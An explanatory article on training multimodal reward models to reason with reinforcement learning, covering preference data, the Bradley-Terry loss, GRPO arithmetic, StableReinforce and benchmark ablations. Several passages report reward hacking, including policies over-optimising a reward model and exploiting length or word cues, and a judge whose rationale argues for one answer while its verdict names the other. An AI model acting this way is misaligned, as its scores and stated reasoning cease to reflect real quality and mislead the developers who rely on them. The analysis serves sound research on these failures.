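# Multimodal reward models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and how well they judge visual correctness

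## What a multimodal reward model is and what it is asked to judge

A multimodal reward model scores or ranks answers to questions about images, standing in for human judgement. The answers come from vision-language models (many papers call them multimodal large language models), which take images and text as input and write text. Developers use the scores to train these models, pick the best of several answers and compare one model with another. Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train many reward models to write out their reasoning, or rationale, before giving a verdict.

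*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a reward model of that name, gives an example of what the job involves. It shows a photograph of a small train with the question "What are the specifics visible in the image?" and two answers. Answer A describes a train with six cars, and Answer B describes a train with four red cars. They describe the track, potted plants and park in nearly the same way. The train has four cars, so B is the better answer. Someone who had only the two texts could do little more than guess, since six cars is as plausible as four.

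### Where preference pairs come from

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair is two responses, A and B, to the same input, with a label marking the better one.

The obvious way to get the label is to pay people for it. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, collected 10,000 human preferences on image conversations for $3,000. They asked crowdworkers to choose the response with fewer hallucinations, which are roughly claims that the image does not support. Workers chose the more helpful response only if they judged the two tied on hallucinations. Under this rule, the miscounted cars are enough to make B the preferred response.

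More careful labelling takes much more time. For *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), over 50 annotators worked for two months to produce about 120,000 ranked pairs, and a single question that needed a long answer took more than eight minutes on average. They scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked the responses overall and wrote down their reasons. To avoid wasting data on ties, annotators supplied a correct answer when all the responses were bad and added an error to one when all were good.

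A stronger model can also do the labelling. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) had 12 vision-language models answer 82,400 instructions and used GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, to rate the answers. The ratings produced 399,400 comparison pairs at about one forty-fifth of the cost of human annotation. On 200 sampled comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, the same rate at which the humans agreed with each other.

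MM-RLHF reports less encouraging results for machine labels. In its tests, even GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was much worse than human experts at comparing responses. The two findings may be compatible. The models behind VLFeedback ranged from very weak to very strong, with average ratings between 2.35 and 4.70 out of 5, so many of its pairs must have been easy to tell apart. MM-RLHF drew its answers from a few of the best models of the time, whose mistakes are subtler. Even if 76% agreement matches the human rate, it also means that about one label in four is disputed.

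Some questions have a known solution, so responses to them can be judged without relying on opinion. For mathematics and instruction following, *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses verifier functions that compare each response with that solution and mark it as chosen or rejected. An open-ended description of a train has no such solution to be compared with.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

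To turn pairs into a scoring function, most developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It takes the probability that one answer beats another to be σ(difference of their scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where r is the score that the model assigns to an answer, given the image and the question.

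Suppose the model gives B a score of 1.2 and A a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −1, σ(−1) about 0.27, and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to raise B's score relative to A's, and the adjustment gets smaller as B's lead grows. At a difference of 3, the loss is only 0.05.

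The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score of 1.2 means little by itself, and comparing scores across different questions is risky. Zang and colleagues found that their model's average score varied with the type of task.

The formula also doesn't include the reason for the preference, so any feature that B has and A lacks can lower the loss if it matches the label often enough in the training data. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) write the difference between two answers as the sum of the behaviour people prefer, a shallow bias that correlates with it (such as certain words), and random variation in phrasing. In the train example, the car count belongs to the preferred behaviour, while B's mention of a colour might become a shallow cue if preferred answers generally contained more adjectives.

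To fix this, they had annotators correct only the wrong segments of a response instead of ranking whole answers, so the two responses in a pair differed only in the corrected facts. For A, that would mean changing only "six" to "four". The team did this for 1,400 prompts, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments per response; 41% of the corrections concerned objects and 16.5% concerned numbers. Zang and colleagues dealt with length bias more bluntly, by discarding pairs in which the chosen response was much longer than the rejected one.

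### What the model outputs

A discriminative reward model outputs a number. To build one, researchers take a vision-language model and replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer called the scalar head, which converts the model's internal state into one value. Sun and colleagues compute the value from the state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Zang and colleagues average over all tokens. They train only the language model and the head and keep the image encoder frozen, so preference training cannot recover a detail of the photograph that the encoder loses. For the train and answer B, such a model might output only 1.2. This score takes little computation, but it does not show whether the cars affected it.

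The reward model in MM-RLHF has one head that writes a critique of the answer and another that computes a score from the question, the answer and that critique. The critique head learns to reproduce human annotators' explanations, which GPT-4o first expanded because they were terse. The scoring head learns through the Bradley-Terry loss, with these expanded explanations as the critiques in its input. When the trained model is used, the scoring head receives the model's own critiques instead.

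Zhang and colleagues measured what the critique contributes on a small test of 170 pairs. A model passed a question only if it ordered every pair of answers to that question correctly. A plain scalar head passed about 50% of questions. Training on the annotators' original notes raised that by 5 points, and training on the expanded notes raised it by 17 points over the scalar head. With human critiques supplied at test time, the pass rate rose to about 90%. This suggests that the scoring step works well once the critique is right, and that writing a correct critique of an answer about an image is the hard part. The 90% somewhat overstates the scorer's accuracy, because a critique by a person who has already ranked the answers can reveal the ranking.

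A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, such as "Response B is better", with or without a rationale, and has no extra head. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic training loss as −log π(w = l | s), the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label l, given a string s that contains the prompt, the question with its image, and both answers. If B is correct and the model gives it a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31, the same as before. But the model now processes both answers together, so it can compare them sentence by sentence.

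Any capable vision-language model can act as a generative judge with only a prompt, though Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *R1-Reward* that this depends heavily on how well the model follows instructions. Written reasoning also makes judging slower. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) report in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* that their model, UnifiedReward, takes about one second to answer directly and about three with a brief rationale.

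These designs do not yet have standard names. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) classifies the critique-then-score model as "semi-scalar", and *BaseReward* (2025) calls the plain scalar head "naive". *VideoRewardBench* (2025) divides trained generative judges into fast-thinking and slow-thinking groups, and the slow-thinking group includes the reasoning models of 2025.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The number of answers a judge evaluates at once is a separate choice from the form of its output, and *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) classifies reward models by both. A pointwise judge scores one answer, while a pairwise judge compares two and picks the better one. Bradley-Terry models have features of both, since they learn from pairs but score answers one at a time.

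The train example exists in both forms. Judged alone, B gets a score of 85 and is criticised for describing the train as "traveling" when it is standing still, and for leaving out a building and a wooden fence. When A and B are judged together, B wins because of the car count, and the judgement does not mention the movement. A also describes the train as travelling, so that error does not affect the comparison. A pairwise verdict can therefore be right even when the winning answer contains a false statement about the image.

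Pairwise judging also requires more judgements as the number of answers grows. Generative judges can be sensitive to the order in which the two answers appear, so Xiong and colleagues run every pair in both orders, which takes K × (K − 1) judgements for K answers. Five answers need 20 comparisons, but only five pointwise scores. An answer's final score is the sum of its relative scores against the others minus the sum of theirs against it. UnifiedReward handles both pairwise and pointwise judging, and Wang and colleagues combine them to build cleaner preference data. They split ten answers into five pairs, have the model pick a winner in each, and then score all ten individually. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser form a new preference pair.

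### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Zang and colleagues trained a chat model this way. Its score on WildVision, a benchmark of questions that real users submitted, rose from 37.5 to 74.6, while its results on knowledge and reasoning tests mostly changed by a point or two. A judge model also scores WildVision, so the rise shows better agreement between two automatic judges and only indirectly suggests that the chat model describes images better.

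Scoring a policy's outputs during training is the most demanding use of a reward model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that these outputs drift away from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. If it extrapolates badly, the result is over-optimisation, where the score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Developers can avoid scoring during training by having the reward model label pairs of outputs in advance and then applying direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on those pairs.

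Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. If the policy generates five descriptions of the train and at least one has the correct count of four cars, a good reward model would score it above any with a count of six.

The evidence on data filtering is mixed. Zang and colleagues found that low scores from their model pointed to hallucinated answers, empty answers and images paired with the wrong text, which suggests that a reward model can clean a training set. But when Sun and colleagues used their earlier reward model to remove 30%, 50% or 70% of a training set, the resulting models scored between 81.2 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, a conversation benchmark, compared with 81.0 without filtering. Scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed.

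The remaining use of reward models is evaluation. Many benchmarks with open-ended answers rely on a commercial model for grading, and Xiong and colleagues built LLaVA-Critic partly as a free replacement.

### Liked, true, or supported by the image

The label on a preference pair can mean that people liked one answer more, that it is factually right, or that the image supports it (visual grounding). For A and B, all three meanings give the same label, but they can easily give different ones. An answer that added "model trains like this have entertained children for over a century" would be true, and some people would like it, but nothing in the photograph supports it. The photograph would fully support a curt "a train with four cars", but people would probably prefer something chattier.

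In a real example from Sun and colleagues, the question is where a photograph was taken. Their reference answer is an airport in Houston, inferred from a sign that welcomes visitors to the city. Their trained model's answer was George Bush Intercontinental, with the claim that the sign gave the airport's name. Sun and colleagues present this as the more helpful answer. The photograph may well show that airport, but Houston has more than one, and the slogan in the reference answer names only the city.

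Datasets mix these meanings to different degrees. The crowdworker instructions of Sun and colleagues put honesty before helpfulness, but they define hallucinations as "inaccuracies unsupported by the image content or real-world knowledge", which combines truth and grounding. VLFeedback rates helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics separately, but for training Li and colleagues prefer the answer with the higher average. If A scored 5, 3 and 5 on these scales and B scored 3, 4 and 5, A would win by 4.33 to 4.00 despite its invented cars. Helpfulness and faithfulness scores also have such similar distributions that Li and colleagues suspect one influences the other.

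Benchmarks for reward models separate the criteria more clearly. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) treats general correctness and preference as separate domains among its six. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) has a separate category for hallucination and takes its reasoning questions from subsets that depend heavily on the image, a sensible precaution since some visual problems can be solved from the text alone.

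The distinction also shows up in training results. When Sun and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 86.3 to 93.4. But its score stayed at 1.8 on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. The policy had learned to write longer answers that were no better grounded.

### From 2023 to May 2025

That failure shaped the first reward model in this line of work. In September 2023, Sun and colleagues brought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to vision-language models and gave the reward model extra facts to check answers against, such as five human-written captions of the image. This "factual augmentation", together with penalties for wrong answers and for length, raised the MMHal-Bench score to 2.1. The method requires someone to have described the image beforehand, which is rare outside research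 datasets.

LLaVA-Critic, introduced in October 2024, was the first open model built as a general-purpose judge of answers about images. Xiong and colleagues trained it on 113,000 judgements, most of them scores and reasons written by GPT-4o, so it largely learned to imitate GPT-4o's judging. Several models followed in early 2025, including a discriminative reward model from Zang's team in January and a critique-based one from MM-RLHF in February.

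UnifiedReward appeared in March. Its training data had about 236,000 examples, covering both answers about images and videos and the quality of generated images and videos. This breadth seems to have helped it judge answers to ordinary image questions. On VL-RewardBench it chose the better answer 66.1% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a version trained for the same number of steps only on judgements of answers about images. But the broader model's training data was also far more varied, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from the tasks being related.

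All these models learned to judge by imitation or from the Bradley-Terry loss. In May 2025 two projects turned to reinforcement learning. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) extended UnifiedReward with long written reasoning. In R1-Reward, Zhang and colleagues recast judging as a task with a checkable answer. The model receives a question and two responses, reasons, names the better response, and earns a reward if its choice matches the label. Later work such as MSRL does the same with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each sampled output with others for the same input. In its plain form, the reward depends only on the verdict, so a rationale that never mentions the number of cars earns as much as one that counts them, as long as both end in B.

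## Training a judge to reason: examples, filtering and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only favour rationales that a model already writes some of the time, and UnifiedReward seldom wrote long ones. Wang and colleagues had trained it to give a score or verdict directly, and to add a justification only where the training data had one. Its successor, UnifiedReward-Think, therefore went through two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, as *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* describes. The model first learned to imitate rationales written by GPT-4o (the cold start), and then its own successful rationales (rejection sampling). GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then trained it on the cases that it had got wrong.

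### The cold start

For the cold start, GPT-4o wrote 5,000 rationales, each comparing two images generated from the same caption. The developers then fine-tuned UnifiedReward to reproduce these rationales. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

One example in the paper compares two generated images of ramen. The rationale scores each image on several dimensions of quality, adds up the scores, and picks the image with the higher total, 26 points to 22.

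With this layout, a reader can redo the sum and see which dimension decided the verdict. But the scores themselves could be wrong, even if the verdict follows from them. Adding up scores also lets a strength on one dimension make up for a failure on another, as the averaged ratings in VLFeedback do.

None of the 5,000 rationales concerns an answer to a question about an image. The developers used the cold start to teach the model the format and structure of a long rationale, and left improving its judging to the later stages.

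### Rejection sampling

Next, the developers ran the model on a much larger and more varied set of preference pairs, covering generated images and videos as well as answers to questions about images and videos. They then fine-tuned the model on the outputs whose verdict matched the label. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning that also introduced GRPO, calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning. This step needs labelled pairs but no more rationales from GPT-4o, because the model now generates its own.

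Most of the pairs came from public collections already used for UnifiedReward, and their labels were produced in different ways. For the Human Preference Dataset, people voted between two generated images, and the image with more votes counts as better. In EvalMuse, at least three annotators rated each generated image from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues paired the highest-rated image for a prompt with the lowest-rated one. For answers to questions about images, the labels come from the LLaVA-Critic data, so a verdict counted as correct is usually one that agrees with GPT-4o.

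The filter is also weaker for judging than for mathematics. A faulty derivation rarely ends in the correct number, but a judge that guesses between A and B is right half the time. Suppose a judge works out the answer for 60% of the pairs and guesses on the other 40%. It gets 80% right, and a quarter of the rationales that pass the filter come from lucky guesses.

Even so, other teams have found rejection sampling useful. *VR-Thinker* (2025), which trains a reward model for videos, follows the same sequence of cold start, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. Its developers explain that after only a short cold start, a model produces too many wrong samples for reinforcement learning to be efficient. In *OmniQuality-R* (2025), on a reward model for image quality, adding rejection sampling before GRPO raised the score on EvalMuse from 0.640 to 0.689.

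### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

Rejection sampling throws wrong outputs away, while GRPO also trains the model to make them less likely. For each preference pair, the model writes a group of outputs, and a simple rule gives each one a reward:

reward = format reward + accuracy reward.

The format reward is 1 if the output has a marked reasoning block followed by a marked answer, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise. A well-formatted output gets a total reward of 2 if its verdict is right and 1 if it is wrong.

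When a judge predicts a quality score instead of choosing between two answers, its reward can give partial credit for close predictions. *OmniQuality-R* reports consistent gains from replacing its right-or-wrong reward with a bell-shaped one.

GRPO next converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an output did than the others for the same input:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

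Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method GRPO builds on, typically needs a second model about the same size as the policy to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

For the train pair, the model might write eight well-formatted outputs. Six choose B, the correct answer, and earn 2 each. The other two choose A and earn 1 each. The mean reward is 14/8 = 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right output gets an advantage of (2 − 1.75)/0.433 = +0.58 and each wrong one gets (1 − 1.75)/0.433 = −1.73. The advantages add up to zero, so the two wrong outputs together weigh as much as the six right ones.

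The format reward makes no difference here because all eight outputs earned it. If one of the two wrong outputs had also broken the format, its reward would have been 0. The advantages would then have been +0.54 for the right outputs, −0.90 for the wrong but well-formatted one, and −2.33 for the malformed one.

Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so if one of the six winning rationales misdescribes the potted plants beside the track, the update makes that misdescription more likely too.

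Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how the size of an update depends on the split in the group. With right-or-wrong rewards, the update points from the wrong outputs towards the right ones, and the standard deviation sets its scale. If k of G outputs are right, that is √(k(G − k))/G. For groups of eight well-formatted outputs, the formulas give these values:

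| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of a right output | Advantage of a wrong output | Scale of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |

An even split of correct and incorrect answers has the largest scale. In mathematics, an even split usually means the problem is at the edge of what the model can solve. For a judge choosing between two answers, it can also mean the judge is purely guessing, in which case GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the correct guesses. Over many pairs these effects should mostly cancel out, but they add noise.

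### Limits on each update

The advantages go into an objective that training tries to maximise. In the form that *DeepSeekMath* gives, it is

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min[ρA_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_i] − βD },

averaged over the training inputs. The first sum runs over the G outputs in the group and the second over the |o_i| tokens of output i. For each token, ρ is its probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the output.

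Clipping keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. The objective stops increasing once ρ rises above 1 + ε for a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for a negative one.

The same limit on the ratio affects rare and common tokens very differently. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which modifies GRPO, gives an example with ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can get credit only up to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. A judge that rarely begins by counting objects can therefore learn to do so only slowly, even when counting leads to right verdicts. *DAPO* raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 to give rare tokens more room.

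The term 1/|o_i| averages over the length of each output, so a token in a long output counts for less than a token in a short one. According to *DAPO*, GRPO therefore doesn't penalise gibberish and repetition enough in very long outputs. *DAPO* proposes giving every token equal weight. A judge that writes long rationales could have the same problem.

The last term, βD, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. D estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

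D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1,

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and reference models give to the token. If they are equal, D is 0. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the current model gives it 0.6, D is 0.19. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.008, which is small beside an advantage of 0.58. It holds the model back mainly when the drift is large or affects many tokens. DAPO's objective leaves it out.

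### Why the mastered cases come out first

If all eight verdicts are right, every output earns 2, which is also the mean, so all the advantages are zero. The eight rounds of reasoning then produce no update apart from the KL penalty. The advantages are also zero if all eight outputs are wrong but well formatted.

Bay and Yearick show that if a model judges a given pair correctly with probability p, a group of G outputs will be unanimous, and therefore wasted, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight outputs, that is about 10% at p = 0.75, 43% at p = 0.9 and 66% at p = 0.95. UnifiedReward-Think's training avoided much of this waste by using correctly judged cases for rejection sampling and saving the incorrectly judged ones for GRPO.

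How much computation such a filter saves depends on the data. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of more than 215,000 mathematics problems. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a judge of image quality with GRPO, only 15.75% of groups (3,282 of 20,832) had identical rewards.

DAPO filters continuously, sampling until each batch contains only prompts with both right and wrong outputs. In its mathematics experiments, adding this step raised the score on a competition test from 42 to 50. The MR-IQA-2 team tried DAPO and got slightly better results, with no groups of identical rewards left. But DAPO needed 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more training time per epoch, so the team kept GRPO for its final system.

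Sorting the cases once, as UnifiedReward-Think does, takes less compute. But the sorting goes out of date as the model improves during GRPO and starts to get some of the remaining cases consistently right. It also keeps cases where all eight outputs are wrong.

Selecting the pairs that the judge gets wrong has another drawback, because some of these apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have the wrong label, and that the judge picks the truly better answer 80% of the time, whatever the label is. It will disagree with 80 of the 100 wrong labels and 180 of the 900 right ones. Of the 260 pairs that go on to GRPO, 80 have a wrong label, so the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 31%. On those 80 pairs, GRPO rewards the judge for choosing the worse answer. These numbers are invented, but the effect is a concern for datasets such as VLFeedback, where humans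 disagree with the machine labels on one comparison in four.

### What each stage added

The developers tested the model after each stage on VL-RewardBench, which groups its pairs into general instructions, hallucination and reasoning. The figures below are macro accuracies, which give the three categories equal weight.

| Stage | Macro accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, before further training | 66.6 | |
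| After the cold start | 66.0 | −0.6 |
| After rejection sampling | 69.3 | +3.3 |
| After GRPO | 72.3 | +3.0 |

The small drop after the cold start is consistent with that stage's purpose, which was to teach the model a new way of writing. The examples were about generated images and did not improve the model's judgement of answers.

These figures don't support the developers' claim that GRPO brings the largest gains, since rejection sampling added slightly more. But a difference of 0.3 points means little on a benchmark of about 1,250 pairs, so the two stages seem to have contributed about equally. GRPO's gains were arguably harder to achieve, because it started from a better model and worked on the cases that were left over.

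Most of the improvement came in the hallucination category, where accuracy rose 14.6 points over the whole pipeline, from 58.1% to 72.7%. Macro accuracy, the mean of the three categories, rose by 5.7 points, so the three together gained about 17. That leaves only about 2.5 points for general instructions and reasoning combined. So training the judge to reason mainly helped it spot claims that the image doesn't support, and did little to improve its verdicts on reasoning problems.

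The table does not show how much of the gain comes from writing a rationale and how much comes from more training on preference pairs. The trained model also beats earlier reward models when it gives only a verdict, so some of the gain does not depend on writing a rationale.

### MSRL: learning to judge from text first

The accuracy reward needs a label for every pair. Labelled pairs with images are scarce and expensive, but labelled pairs of text-only answers are plentiful. Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind UnifiedReward, published MSRL (multi-stage reinforcement learning) in March 2026. It uses text-only pairs for most of the training and adds images late. It starts from InternVL3.5, a general vision-language model that had not yet been trained as a judge.

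Training began with text alone. The team fine-tuned the model on 40,000 examples with written rationales to teach it the format, then ran GRPO on 400,000 labelled text pairs. The source dataset for those pairs also contains machine-written rationales, but the team did not use them because it had observed that large-scale imitation generalised less well than reinforcement learning. The image encoder and the projector, which passes the encoder's output to the language model, stayed frozen throughout.

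For the next round of GRPO, the team took about 19,400 preference pairs involving images or videos and replaced the visuals with captions written by GPT-5. The judge still receives only text, but the task now resembles judging real images and videos, because it has to compare each answer with a description of a scene. Its reward increases by 0.2 if it correctly names the type of task, such as image understanding or video generation. To keep the model from forgetting what it had learned, the team mixed in one earlier text example for every five new ones.

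Training first uses images in a step called cross-modal knowledge distillation, which is fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, the caption-trained judge writes several rationales using the image's caption. The team takes the majority verdict, discards rationales that disagree with it or break the format, and keeps the remaining one in which the model has the most confidence. The model then learns to produce the caption and that rationale from the image itself, so from this point on it describes the image before comparing the answers. Because the majority verdict replaces a human label, the model learns any error that most of the rationales share.

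Only the last round of GRPO in MSRL uses images and videos. It has 20,038 pairs, of which 8,000 concern answers to questions about images. Excluding the repeated examples, fewer than one in twenty of the pairs in MSRL's reinforcement learning include an image or video.

To see what each part contributes, the team removed parts of the 8-billion-parameter version one at a time and tested each result on VL-RewardBench. The baseline is the same vision-language model, fine-tuned on labelled multimodal pairs to give a verdict without a rationale. It averages 66.6, the same as UnifiedReward.

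| Version | General (%) | Hallucination (%) | Reasoning (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| Full MSRL | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without GRPO on captions | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Without distillation to images | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Without GRPO on images | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

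Removing the text stage lowers the score most, by 7.1 points, but this also removes the 40,000 examples that taught the model to write rationales, so the figure overstates the effect of GRPO on text alone. Removing GRPO on images lowers the score by 3.3 points, removing distillation by 2.5 and removing GRPO on captions by 1.6. These losses add up to 14.5 points, more than the 9.3 that the full method gains over the baseline, so the stages must partly depend on one another.

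Removing the text stage lowers accuracy by 12.7 points on general instructions, but by only 4.8 on hallucination and 4.0 on reasoning. Without GRPO on images, accuracy on hallucination is 74.6%, almost the same as the baseline's 74.5%. These results suggest that a judge can learn from text what a good answer looks like, but needs images to learn whether the answer fits the picture.

The 4-billion-parameter version of MSRL complicates that account. It gained 15.1 points over its baseline on hallucination and only 5.8 on general instructions, roughly the reverse of the pattern at 8 billion. The two versions' average gains were almost identical, at 9.2 and 9.3 points, so the overall benefit looks much more reliable than any explanation based on single categories. The similar averages also give little support to the team's claim that larger models benefit more, which rests on a wider comparison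 of models from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Results on Multimodal RewardBench also suggest that much of what MSRL teaches isn't visual. The 8-billion-parameter version's average accuracy rose from 76.2% to 80.5%, mostly because its safety accuracy rose from 84.3% to 96.4%. Its accuracy on visual question answering rose only from 87.3% to 88.6%, and on the combined general and reasoning questions it fell from 65.7% to 64.2%. A judge can learn a good deal about unsafe answers from text, so one would expect this kind of training to improve safety accuracy substantially.

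The team also looked for the best mix of caption examples and older text examples for the caption stage, testing on VL-RewardBench with GPT-5's captions in place of the images. Accuracy ranged from 73.8% to 75.5% and was highest with four caption examples for each text example. The team reports a clear degradation when it left out the older text, but the model trained without it scored 74.6%, higher than two of the four mixes.

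A judge that never saw the images came within half a point of the full model's 75.9%. This test doesn't show whether that is because GPT-5's captions contain nearly everything needed to judge these pairs or because the wording of the answers often reveals the better one.

Comparisons between MSRL and other teams' models need care because reported scores for the same model can differ. Wang and colleagues list UnifiedReward at 70.8% on VL-RewardBench, while the UnifiedReward-Think team measured it at 66.6%. The baselines that the MSRL team trained itself better show what the method adds.

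The paper also prints a rationale from the finished judge. The question is what protects a building from the people outside, and both answers name a barrier or fencing. The judge first generates a caption describing "a historic multi-story building". Its rationale then criticises answer B for assuming that the building is historically significant, on the grounds that the image does not directly support this, and the judge chooses A. The paper presents this as a well-grounded judgement, and with A as the label, the output would earn the full reward for format and accuracy.

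## Keeping training stable and the rationale consistent with the verdict

Reinforcement learning can improve a judge, but training can also collapse. In R1-Reward, Zhang and colleagues applied Reinforce++, an existing algorithm related to PPO, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba. After about 150 steps, the loss was no longer a valid number, and the model filled its responses to the maximum length with garbled text.

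Zhang and colleagues' modified version, StableReinforce, avoids the collapse with two numerical fixes. It also adds a reward for rationales that agree with the verdict, because the judge had begun to produce rationales favoring one answer and verdicts favoring the other. They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026.

### A loss of 19,930

Reinforce++ uses the same clipped probability ratio ρ as GRPO. When the advantage is negative, clipping only guards against a large fall in the token's probability. It has no effect if the probability has risen since the model generated the output.

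Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a token had a log-probability of −10 when the model wrote it, and now has −0.1. Its probability has risen from about 0.00005 to 0.90, so ρ = e^9.9 = 19,930. With an advantage of −1 and ε = 0.2, the loss is

−min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) = −min(−19,930, −1.2) = 19,930.

The other three tokens in the example have losses of 1.1, −0.5 and 67.1, so this one token accounts for over 99% of the total. With an even larger difference, the exponential can overflow and crash the run.

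Probabilities can drift this far when developers drop the KL penalty and make several updates from the same batch of outputs. Both practices are common, and R1-Reward starts with a KL coefficient of 0.

The fix, called pre-clip, limits the difference in log-probabilities to between −6.9 and 6.9 before taking the exponential, which keeps ρ between 0.001 and 1,000. In the example, the loss drops from 19,930 to 1,000, and the token has no effect on the update because a small change in its probability no longer changes the loss. Less extreme tokens keep their full effect, including the one with a loss of 67.1, whose ρ of 134 is within the limits.

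### One error among 256 verdicts

The other numerical problem arises in Reinforce++, which standardises advantages over a whole batch rather than within the group of outputs for one input, as GRPO does. As the judge improves, nearly all the rewards in a batch become equal and their standard deviation shrinks towards zero.

Zhang and colleagues describe a batch with 255 rewards of 1 and one of 0. The mean is 0.996 and the standard deviation is 0.062. Each right verdict therefore gets an advantage of +0.06, and the wrong one gets about −16, which is as large in magnitude as the other 255 advantages combined.

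StableReinforce zeroes any advantage more than three standard deviations from the mean. In this example, that discards the only error in the batch, leaving 255 small positive advantages for verdicts the judge already gets right.

This can also happen in much less extreme batches. If a share q of the verdicts is wrong and there are only two reward values, a wrong verdict's advantage is −√((1 − q)/q), which is below −3 when q is under 10%. In a batch of 256, the filter keeps all the errors if there are 26 but discards them all if there are 25. Capping the advantage at −3 would keep those 25 in the update with less weight.

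Discarding them can be reasonable, though. When a judge's verdicts match 255 labels and differ from one, that one label may well be wrong, and R1-Reward's data includes machine-labelled collections such as VLFeedback. Giving a faulty label 255 times the weight of a sound one would be worse than ignoring it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the same instability to GRPO, but whether this filter has any effect there depends on the group size. In a group of eight outputs, no advantage can exceed √7 (about 2.65), whatever the rewards, so the filter would never be triggered.

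The R1-Reward paper also considers leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, but rejects this because extreme values could dominate when the rewards vary a lot. That objection seems weak, since R1-Reward's rewards all lie between 0 and 2, and no undivided advantage could be larger than 2.

### Rationales that argue for the other answer

During training, the judge sometimes reasoned that response 2 was better and then answered "1". In the train example, the judge would argue for A, with its six cars, and then answer B. Because B matches the label, training reinforces the whole output, including the argument for A. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may come to treat the rationale as irrelevant and fill it with repetition or noise.

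Rewarding only the verdict discourages the judge from contradicting a correct rationale. But it can encourage contradiction if the judge has learned a cue in the wording that predicts the label better than its own reading of the image does. On pairs where the cue and the reading disagree, the judge gets more reward by following the cue, and it loses none for giving a verdict that contradicts its rationale.

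Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, a paper on text-only judges, put this in a formula. The expected reward for verdicts is

E[π(v* | ξ)],

where ξ is the question with its two answers, v* is the correct verdict, and π is the probability that the judge gives that verdict. The rationale has dropped out, and only the verdict counts.

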